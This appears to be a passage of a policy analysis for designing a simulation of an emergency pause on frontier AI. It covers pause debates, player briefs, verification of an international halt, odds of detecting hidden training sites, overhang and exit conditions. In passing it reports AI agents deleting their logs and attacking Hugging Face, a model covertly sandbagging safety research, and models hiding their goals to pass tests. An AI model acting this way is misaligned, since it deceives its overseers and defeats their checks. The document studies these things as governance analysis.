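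Advocates of stopping now argue that developers cannot yet tell whether a model has the right goals, that they expect to build much more capable models soon, and that a mistake at that level may be impossible to correct. On this view, waiting for a clear warning is a gamble that it will come in time. Soares compares AI to a bridge whose engineers disagree about whether its chance of collapse is small or very large. He argues that the authorities would close such a bridge immediately and would not praise the commutes it might make possible.

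Amodei rejects the comparison. He thinks the danger depends on how carefully people build AI, rather than being a fixed probability, and that careful developers can make it very small. He also argues that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. Earlier in the year, he had written that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he saw no way to persuade them to stop.

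Much depends on how confidently anyone can predict whether governments could agree on a stop and enforce it. This has no close precedent and may be as hard to predict as misalignment. A person who thinks a 10% chance of misalignment is too uncertain to act on should be wary of treating a Chinese refusal as certain. Krueger's side has the opposite weakness, because an indefinite moratorium needs every major state to keep complying for years, and checking compliance is itself a hard problem.

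Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects to the strategy that Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays at the front so that rivals will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz argues that rivals will also copy its speed, and that its practices are still woefully inadequate for superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the strategy works to some extent from second place. A's chief executive therefore has a weaker reason to refuse a pause than the brief might suggest, and someone at the table should be ready to say so.

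Mowshowitz and Amodei largely agree that the United States has other ways to hold China back, chiefly by restricting chips, and enough of an advantage that it can take reasonable precautions.

### Those who see self-interest

Other critics doubt the motives of people who propose slowing down. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Sacks was accusing Anthropic of doing this by supporting requirements that a rich company can meet and a new one can't.

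Karpf (2026) is similarly suspicious in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, though he wants more regulation. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it asked everyone to slow down, and was preparing to go public. Even if Amodei is sincere, Karpf would not let the leading company, or the industry, decide how to police itself.

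Anthropic's proposals give some support to each side of this dispute. A company seeking protection would probably want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields anyone who complies from lawsuits. Amodei rejects both provisions in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas and that obeying it should not protect a company from liability. His proposed rules would apply to the few companies with frontier models, not to small start-ups. But those companies include everyone who might overtake Anthropic. Karpf's demand that somebody outside the industry should decide is close to what Amodei and OpenAI say they want, but it remains unresolved who would draft the law.

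Under the previous section's payoffs, with the prize split 0.7 to 0.3 and L at 3, pausing together instead of racing raises the leader's payoff from −0.20 to 0.55 and the follower's from −0.60 to 0.15, a gain of 0.75 for each. The follower still has something to fear, because pausing means agreeing to stay second. It could get 0.30 by breaking the agreement. A's proposal can therefore be good for B even if it is also convenient for A, so B can decide whether to accept second place or ask for something in return without first deciding whether A is sincere.

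A designer can also test whether proposals for a joint pause are sincere by giving the same brief, with the same concern about misalignment, to a leading company in half of the games and to a trailing one in the rest. If players propose a pause only when they are ahead, that supports the critics' view of the role, though not necessarily of any real person in it.

Another objection is that a body able to stop AI development worldwide would itself be dangerous. thezvi reports that some opponents called even the preparations for coordination "international tyranny", and finds this absurd when the request was only for tools that nobody has yet decided to use. The objection deserves a fuller answer once a pause has begun, because an emergency power with no end date could outlast the emergency. This is one reason A's order expires after 30 days. The player most worried about tyranny may be the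 one who insists on that clause, and a good brief makes securing it one of that player's goals.

### The briefs

The briefs below combine these positions into roles for the test case. They describe offices rather than people so that players don't imitate Altman or Trump. The Chinese conditions and reasons are inferences, and a designer should change them between runs to see how much they affect the results. Players may abandon their condition during the game, as Anthropic did in February, if they write down what changed their minds.

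| Role | Goal | Condition for pausing | Powers | Likely reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of company A, based on Anthropic | Build powerful AI safely, before authoritarian states do | Up to six weeks alone; longer only if other leading developers verifiably stop | Stop A's training and inference; share evidence; admit evaluators | The state project would carry on |
| Head of company B, based on OpenAI | Stay at the frontier under rules that bind everyone | An incident in B's own model, or a limit that applies to all | Stop B's work; test B's model for A's fault | No single company should set the pace |
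| US president | Stay well ahead of China without permanent regulation | An alarming briefing and a lead that survives the pause | Restrict particular models; call Beijing | A pause looks like surrendering the lead |
| China's leader | Keep AI under human control and close the gap | The US stops too and offers something, such as chips | Stop or speed up the state project; answer the incident channel | The pause would freeze China in third place |
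| Campaigner for a ban | End frontier development until it is safe and the public agrees | None; wants to stop now | Public pressure; support for or attacks on any deal | A 30-day pause gives cover for resuming |

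## Modelling compliance with an international halt

China's leader and the US president could both get what their briefs ask for and still refuse to sign, because neither can see what the other's computers are doing. A model of a halt therefore needs rules for cheating that cover how a state could carry on in secret, how likely the others are to notice, and whether they would notice in time to act.

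Most proposals limit the number of operations (individual additions and multiplications) that chips can perform in a training run. The total is the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. Inspectors can calculate the most operations a site could have performed by counting chips and days, even though they can't see how capable a half-trained model will be.

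### What a state has to check

A state has to confirm that declared data centres do only what their owners say, and find any undeclared ones. Most available methods work much better on declared sites.

| What to check | Main methods | What they can reveal | How ready they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Sales records, owners' reports, counts on site | Chips missing from the declared stock | Usable now, but tracing chips already sold would be slow |
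| Data centres | Satellite images, visits, inspections at short notice | Undeclared sites, or extra chips at declared ones | Usable now, if inspectors can get in |
| Power use | Grid records, thermal images | Large loads that nobody can explain | Usable now for large sites, weak for small ones |
| Training runs | Inspectors on site, devices that record network traffic | Training disguised as inference | Inspectors could start now; the devices are at the pilot stage |
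| Research staff | Interviews, whistleblower schemes, intelligence | Banned research | Usable now, but depends on people talking |
| Published methods | Reading papers and code, comparing training code with an approved list | Techniques that someone developed during the halt | Usable now, but misses what people keep secret |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that physical inspections could begin immediately, given access to the data centres. Chips that report their location would reduce the number of inspections needed, but that technology is at an early stage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add that if nobody knew where the chips were, owners could probably avoid location reporting, for instance by not updating the firmware.

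An inspector in a data centre can see that the chips are busy, but not whether they are serving customers or training a new model. To find out, inspectors could attach a network tap, which copies the traffic between machines, and store a short digital fingerprint of each packet. They would later rerun a random sample of the declared work on a computer they trust and compare the results with the record. If 1% of the declared work is false and each check is reliable, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false item. Sampling could therefore make cheating at a declared site very risky.

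The verification equipment is not ready. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its pilot, which runs on a single rack of Nvidia chips. According to *Fides*, an open-source testbed for the same approach, Amodo has graded the 17 pieces of engineering it needs: four are active, six have not started and seven are not on track. IFP, a US think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly argues that early investment would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security worry. He expects much more political resistance to detailed rules for mobile devices, such as AI-enabled weapons.

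People may expose a secret project sooner than machines do. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for a state to interview many of them. Suppose a secret project employs 200 people, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of exposing it each month. The chance that at least one of them exposes it in a given month is 63%. With 20 people, it is just under 10%. AI that does research makes cheating easier to hide, because the project needs fewer people who might talk.

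### The Halt and the draft treaty

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out MIRI's preferred strategy. Countries would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. They would later use it to begin a Halt, a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until researchers have justified confidence that work can resume without a catastrophe. That might take decades. Barnett and Scher concede that a Halt would be hard to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. They leave its main practical questions open, including which chips governments would need to monitor and how.

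The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published six months later answers many of these questions. Its limits on training are much lower than the scale of the leading models:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The state reports the code, data and expected total in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
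| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

A second rule backs these up by barring anyone from keeping a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak, a cluster of 16 needs 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴. A small company could therefore train small models freely, but would need years to break the main limit.

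The treaty also bans research that would make frontier models more capable or would undermine verification. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but think a limit on computing power would fail without it. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that takes 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, so nobody would have to report it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. Inspectors would therefore allow only approved techniques in monitored runs, and an unfamiliar technique would be evidence that someone had done banned research.

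Enforcement begins with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and can escalate to disrupting a project. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, one of its authors also discusses destroying infrastructure. The treaty presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a violator was trying to build.

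Two provisions matter particularly in an emergency. The treaty's technical body can pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring finds worrying behaviour. Its director-general can also tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree to keep the change. Short-notice inspections are slower because they need approval from an executive council that initially has only those two members and decides by consensus. Taken alone, this rule would let China block an inspection in China and the United States block one at company A. The treaty lets each country use its own satellites and intelligence services, and players would probably depend on them.

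In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it then. They assumed frontier training would keep needing thousands of specialised chips, and that governments would act before anyone had trained a dangerous model. They acknowledged that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but considered this less dangerous than letting a handful of people control a superintelligence.

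### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Much of the treaty follows nuclear agreements. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons, is a precedent for a numerical limit. The START treaty of 1991 is a precedent for setting the limit below what countries already have, since it required each side to give up more than 4,000 warheads. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

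AI should be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. Advanced chips come from a few companies, and inspectors could track them from the factory, whereas many countries have their own uranium deposits.

Most of the other differences between AI and nuclear weapons make a halt on AI harder to enforce. Seismographs can detect an underground nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but no comparable signal reveals a training run. The compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls threefold each year, whereas the uranium needed for a bomb does not. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, while each new warhead needs its own fissile material.

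Nuclear treaties and an AI halt also need different success rates. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. Many people still count the treaty as a success because far more countries could have built them. Scher and colleagues regard even one superintelligence built outside their agreement as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If ten states could build one and each has a 1% chance a year of doing so in secret, the chance that at least one succeeds within 20 years is 87%. A designer who takes a compliance rate from arms control needs to check how many violations would make the halt fail in the scenario.

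### The AI Futures Project's verified slowdown

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan with a less drastic aim. In its scenario, which the project calls Plan A, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A is mostly a slowdown, with a pause in the middle. According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), companies train much larger models under supervision in the early 2030s. In mid-decade they stop at models about as able as human geniuses and work on alignment before deploying millions of them. The two governments track 98.5% of AI chips through audited "whitesites". The plan allows one to two years to develop the verification technology, and assumes it would take about ten years for anyone to assemble enough untraceable computing power.

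The draft treaty bans research, while Plan A has companies share it. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that they should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. Plan A relies on cheats having too few chips to make much use of the published methods. Because a secret project can copy a method but not a data centre, the plan also aims to get most progress from larger training runs and less from better methods.

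In the plan's scenario, the world has computing power equivalent to about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so even 98.5% coverage leaves the equivalent of 3 million. The scenario assumes that a secret project has about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total, and therefore falls far behind. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

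Each government can enforce the deal by destroying the other's computing power, if it accepts losing its own. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan says almost nothing about how governments would decide whether a particular use is allowed without resorting to that destruction. In a game, a player whose only penalty is ruinous for both sides will probably let small violations pass. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that monitoring can show whether a state broke a rule but not why it should keep accepting the rule as the balance of power changes. He adds that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors, so the plan's description of the system as "trustless" isn't really accurate.

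Plan A would also arrive too late for company A. If A and B both stop, the rival state's project needs nine months to catch up, which is less than the minimum time the plan allows for developing verification technology. An emergency halt would have to begin with crude visual checks, like those in the AI Futures Project's scenario about competing AIs.

### A hidden site with 10,000 chips

Suppose the United States and China agree to a halt after A's emergency, but the state project keeps one site secret. It has 10,000 chips, which would cost about $310 million at the 2025 price of H100s, and each delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The project wants to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations:

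10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the site uses 14 megawatts, about as much as 11,000 or 12,000 American homes. That might attract attention in a remote area, but not beside a steelworks. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the site each month, they have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.9^9.5) of finding it before the nine-and-a-half-month run ends.

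Governments also have to stop the work at the site after inspectors find it. If they need two months to confirm the finding and agree on a response, inspectors have only seven and a half months to find the site, and their chance of finding it in time falls to 55%.

The 10% monthly chance of discovery could apply to every hidden site, or it could be an average in which half the sites have a 20% chance and the other half are too well hidden for inspectors to ever find. In the second case, inspectors have only a 44% chance of finding the site in time, and searching for longer hardly helps. A facilitator can represent this case by secretly deciding at the start whether the site can be found.

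If methods become six times as efficient each year, an equivalent run begun six months later needs only 1/√6 as many operations and takes about 118 days. It would finish less than two weeks after a run that began at once, but inspectors would have four months to catch it instead of nine and a half, and their chance of catching it would fall from 63% to 34%. At the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the later run would take 167 days and inspectors would have a 44% chance of catching it.

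This assumes that inspectors cannot find idle chips. If they find sites by tracing chips through sales records, a state gains nothing by leaving the chips switched off. The sixfold rate may also be too high for a small secret project. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In the paper's hypothetical example, the same technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A designer should use a lower rate for smaller sites, and a rate close to one if a research ban is working.

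A state deciding whether to cheat would compare the gain from success (G) with the penalty for getting caught (P). If q is the chance that inspectors catch it in time, cheating is worthwhile when (1 − q) × G > q × P. To deter cheating, the penalty must be about 0.6 times the gain if q is 63%, and about twice the gain if q is 34%. Sanctions might be enough in the first case, but in the second they would hardly deter a state that expects superintelligence to make it dominant.

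The other side has to decide how much an unsuccessful search should reassure it. If the American player starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of a hidden site, nine months of searching without finding one should reduce this to about 9%. If half of all hidden sites are undiscoverable, it should fall only to about 12%, which may not be enough to keep an anxious president in the agreement.

### What smaller training runs do to the limits

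Anthropic's figures of 4 December 2026 suggest that a party cheating on a halt may need fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than that, counting reinforcement learning. Four days earlier, David Sacks had criticised a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations as costly for smaller developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it was about 100 times below the level of leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷. That estimate was at least ten times too high for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

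Sacks was objecting to a threshold for domestic regulation, which determines whose models must follow safety rules and prohibits nothing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), on a Chinese technology site. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, and has proposed 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

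For an international halt, lowering the limit has a drawback. The hidden site can break a lower limit much faster:

| Total operations | Who uses this threshold | Time on 10,000 chips | Chance of finding the site in time | Chips that would take 289 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | Anthropic's earlier starting point | 289 days | 63% | 10,000 |
| 10²⁵ | Anthropic's proposal since June | 29 days | 10% | 1,000 |
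| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft treaty | 3 days | 1% | 100 |

If a dangerous model needs only 10²⁴ operations, inspectors have almost no chance of interrupting a run at this site. They have to find the chips before the run starts, and look for groups of a hundred as well as ten thousand. This is why the draft treaty needs its 16-chip rule. A simulation with a low training limit but no chip tracking relies on luck to detect violations.

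In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the LessWrong forum, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Plan A requires supervised projects to advance quickly enough that unmonitored chips never become dangerous, and backslashN feared that those chips might be dangerous already. Another commenter concluded that Plan A's pause could not last as long as intended.

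Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest models could have used more, because the statement said only "most". He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods would reduce this to about 10²⁶. If he is right, the hidden site would still need 289 days to match Fable 5.0, and longer to match its successors. The statement also concerns models that a company with excellent researchers trained efficiently, and a secret project might be less efficient.

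A limit of 10²⁶ operations on each run now looks too high to halt frontier development, since it would have permitted most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The case for tracking chips is stronger than before, although the task has become harder. Another option is to limit the total computing power that a company uses for research, which would also cover large numbers of small experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, favours this and uses a model in which

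software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

where the labour can come from people or AI. With labour unchanged, cutting research computing power by 90% would slow software progress by about 65%. Inspectors would then need to know what each company uses its chips for. In November, the AI Futures Project proposed verified disclosures of this kind as a first step towards pacing AI.

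### Open-weight models and models that already exist

Someone violating the halt may not have to train a model from scratch, because they could start from an existing one. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models that Scher and colleagues use as examples, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, several times the treaty's main limit. A halt could prevent their successors, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

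The treaty's lower limit for further training, 10²³ operations, is meant to stop people from improving such models. The hidden site would reach it in seven hours. Even a cluster of 16 chips, the largest allowed without monitoring, would reach it in six months. Its owner would break the rules after 18 days by passing 10²² operations without approval, but no inspector would be monitoring the cluster.

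Training after pre-training can make a model much more capable. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical results in pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, against 137 for GPT-4.5, which had done better in pre-training. A simulation designer should therefore assume that a party that breaks the halt needs a much shorter training run if it starts from an open-weight model than if it starts from scratch, and should shorten the run further if the best open-weight models are close to the frontier.

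Scher and colleagues want countries to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments would also have to control inference, which takes more invasive measures. In the test case, it may already be too late for that, because A's suspect model exists and the treaty's training limits do not require anyone to switch it off. Barnett and Scher's Halt would suit this emergency better because it covers deployment.

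If A has the only copies, its government can order them shut down and invite Chinese inspectors to watch. If somebody has stolen the weights, inspectors have to search for any group of machines that can run the model, which may be far smaller than a site that could train it. The designer should give these groups their own monthly chance of being found, well below the 10% for a site with 10,000 chips, and should not treat a successful search for training runs as evidence that the stolen model is no longer running.

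## Modelling what a pause changes and how it ends

Even if everyone complies, a pause helps only if people use the time well. Chip factories keep running during the pause, so developers have more computing power when it ends. A simulation needs rules for what people achieve during the pause, what they give up, and what happens when work resumes.

### What the time can buy

A six-month pause would give A's safety team time to find out why the agents deleted their logs. A's security team could use it to protect the model's weights, and Congress could use it to write a law. These jobs take different amounts of time, so the facilitator should rule on each separately.

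*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also by Gan, has the most detailed model of the gain from safety research. It covers an 18-month "takeoff", which starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that beats top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, the scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe. One more month of pause is worth roughly

m × R − w

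where m is the share of later danger that a month of safety research removes, R is the total danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger from the model that already exists. At the start, m is 0.086, R is 1.386 (which corresponds to the 75%) and w is only 0.002. The first month of pause therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 72%. From about month 16, another month of pause does more harm than good, because the existing model has become dangerous and there is little danger ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

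Company A's order also shuts down the suspect model, which brings w close to zero unless copies are running elsewhere. Even a late pause is then worthwhile if researchers learn something from it.

Much depends on what the developer does with the computers it is no longer using for capability research. For a six-month pause at the start of the takeoff, Gan's equations give these results:

| Use of the computers during the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
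|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| All of them serve customers | 66% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | 57% |
| Safety research also gets the 50% that capability research was using | 37% |

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan chose a value that matches the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict outside assessment could cut the 75% to about 40%. If safety research were half as productive, the last figure in the table would be 55%. The figures also assume that the developer resumes at its old pace and does not use its extra chips to catch up.

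Security work may be a more predictable use of the time. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or copy research secrets. Suppose the rival state has a 10% chance each month of stealing A's best model, and six months of security work would cut this to 2%. The chance of a theft in the year after the pause would fall from 72% to 22%. But if the defences improve only at the end of the pause, the chance of a theft during it is still 47%.

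The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee four months after its introduction, so a facilitator should not let a new statute pass during a 30-day pause.

### What a pause costs

After a joint six-month pause, A and B would lead the state project by three months instead of nine. Parrack thinks the United States could rebuild such a lead because it has about nine times China's AI computing power. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, A would regain the six months of lost lead in just under seven months.

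This argument does not help A against B, which is also American, and it depends on export controls continuing to work. Parrack is also defending a slower pace of research, not a complete stop. He suggests that a steady pace might be no slower overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A full stop gives up more of the lead, and the longer it lasts, the more time a secret project has to finish.

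Customers also have to wait for better models. The cheapest policy of its type in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* devotes every computer to safety research for seven and a half months. Customers lose about half the value of AI services over two years, but only 4.1% over five, because the services are worth much more in the later years. An average like this doesn't show the losses of people who can't wait, such as patients who need a treatment in the first two years.

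A pause that covers inference also disrupts existing services. The June export controls kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI*. A pause that stops only training lets the ambulance dispatchers in the test case keep their software, but it also leaves the suspect model running.

### The jump when work resumes

An overhang is the stock of unused chips and methods that builds up during a pause. A designer can estimate its size by multiplying the growth in chips by the growth in efficiency. The result is the growth in effective computing power, which measures what developers could train with the chips and methods they have.

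Epoch AI, a research group, found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a similar figure for total installed capacity, which grew 2.6 times in a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training becomes more efficient each year, with the computation needed to reach a given capability falling about sixfold. The paper puts the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks onto one scale of capability, then compares each model's capability with its training computation.

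Growth over six months is the square root of growth over a year. If only training stops, effective computing power at the end is higher by a factor of

√2.5 × √6 ≈ 1.58 × 2.45 ≈ 3.9

If research on algorithms stops too, only the chips improve and the factor is about 1.6.

Without a pause, effective computing power would grow 15-fold a year (2.5 × 6). A jump of 1.6 is worth about two months of that growth, so the developer resumes four months behind where it would have been:

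| What stops for six months | Jump at the end | Progress regained at once | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3.9 times | 6 months | Little or none |
| Training, with algorithm research at half speed | 2.5 times | 4 months | 2 months |
| Training and algorithm research | 1.6 times | 2 months | 4 months |
| Training, algorithm research and the supply of new chips | None | None | 6 months |

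Even in the first row, the pause delays the next model. Suppose A's successor needed two more months of training when the pause began. With 3.9 times the effective computing power, A might finish the run in about two weeks, if it could use all the extra power efficiently. The successor would then arrive six and a half months after the pause began, instead of two. Later models could arrive almost on their original dates, but A's engineers would have four and a half more months to build better monitors before they had to watch a stronger system.

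A ban on large training runs would probably leave much of the research on algorithms intact. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations behind two leading families of open models. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight H100 chips. These estimates count the computation in published experiments, but not in failed attempts or later tests at full scale. The experiments have also grown about 2.5 times a year, so a limit would now slow research more than the historical record suggests. The second row of the table may therefore be a better default than the first for a pause that stops only training.

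The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year, which implies a jump of 1.6 to 11 times after a training-only pause. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. A long pause that allows algorithm research could also become harder to enforce, because limits on computing power would gradually stop working.

In Gan's takeoff model, better AI also speeds up research. Stopping all capability research for six months delays the end of the takeoff by 2.4 months if the pause begins at the start, and by 4.4 months if it begins at month 12. Gan assumes that computing power quadruples each year, which is faster than Epoch AI's estimate and makes catching up after a pause easier.

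It is less clear whether a jump is more dangerous than the same progress in small steps. Gan's model treats the danger of training stronger models as proportional to the progress made, so the speed makes no difference. If the danger instead grew with the square of each step, measured in months of normal progress, one six-month jump would be four times as dangerous as four steps of a month and a half (36 against 4 × 2.25 = 9). A designer who believes this should limit how fast developers may use their accumulated chips. For instance, the rules could let each new training run use at most 1.4 times the effective computing power of the last, with tests in between, so that a 3.9-fold jump takes four runs.

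### "Pause to do what?"

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. He cited the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Patel replied that "pausing right now would increase the risk of AI takeover" and asked, "Pause to do what?", according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026).

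Patel would support a pause just before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better and better AI systems. Its purpose would be to ensure the systems about to start the explosion were well monitored, aligned and capable enough to align their successors. He warned that a global pause would be hard to sustain and that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during it. If the pause collapsed, developers could pass through the most dangerous stage faster than if they had never stopped.

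Patel is right to ask that a pause have a purpose, since the developer in Gan's scenario gains far more from six months of safety research than from six months of serving customers. But even if researchers learn nothing, a 12-month pause at the start of Gan's takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points. The developer resumes with more computing power and so spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models. If the pause starts after about month 13, it raises the risk instead, because the developer spends the year with a model that is already dangerous.

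Patel's conclusion about an early pause therefore needs a further assumption, such as that large jumps are disproportionately dangerous, or that governments will accept only one long pause, so using it now leaves none for later. The debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) includes the related objection that if developers pause now, people still won't understand what is at stake. A designer can test the single-pause case in a race game by giving players one pause token and recording when they use it.

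Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, answers Patel's question in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) by arguing that labs should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during the intelligence explosion, and the labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. On this view, a pause now makes possible the later one that Patel wants.

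Christiano's proposal might also leave less of an overhang. If developers kept training with existing methods, they would use new chips as they arrived. Effective computing power would grow 2.5 times a year instead of 15 times, with no sudden jump from putting idle chips to use. A's emergency order would still have to stop the successor, because the suspect model's fault may come from methods that A already uses.

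In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

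Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, so six months would only be enough to start the talks. The plan's weakness is that the state project gains a month on A for every month of negotiation. China's player may therefore prefer to keep talking unless the American player sets a credible deadline.

In the test case, A can answer Patel's question more easily than Sanders could, because its engineers have a suspect model, deleted logs and two disrupted cities to investigate.

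### Safety research without stronger models

Researchers do not need a stronger model to find out why the suspect model deleted its logs. But a fix that works on the suspect model may fail on its successor, and some faults may appear only in more capable systems. If so, a pause stops helping once researchers have learned what they can from the models they have.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests how much this matters for the timing of a 12-month pause. If safety knowledge carries over fully to later models, the best time to pause is at the very start, even if research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff. If half of the knowledge is also lost, the best time is month nine. Pausing then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause, so on these assumptions waiting for better models helps only slightly. Waiting would matter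 more if some essential discovery were impossible with today's models, which Gan's smooth curves don't allow for.

Extra computing power cannot fully make up for weaker models. In Gan's model, giving safety research 20 times its usual share of computing power makes it only 2.7 times as fast. Help from AI assistants is also limited, since A's order allows its safety team only isolated copies of its best one. OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model covertly did worse on some safety research, so a facilitator who credits A with AI-assisted safety research should ask which model is assisting and who checks its work.

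### Choosing an exit condition

The order should also say what ends the pause. The main options can all fail in both directions:

| Exit condition | How the pause can end too early | How it can last too long |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Nobody has found the fault yet | The fault is fixed, but the date is months away |
| Passed tests | The model hides its goals, or developers train it to pass | No available test can provide the required confidence |
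| Safety case | Assessors accept a weak argument | Assessors can always ask for more evidence |
| Vote | A party that wants to race withdraws its support | A party that gains from the pause blocks its end |

A fixed end date is easy to enforce, but the evidence available by then could be strong or weak. Suppose A tests the suspect model for six months and finds nothing. If the tests had a 50% chance each month of exposing a misaligned model, the probability that the model is misaligned falls from 10% to 0.2%. If the monthly chance was only 10%, the probability falls to 5.6%.

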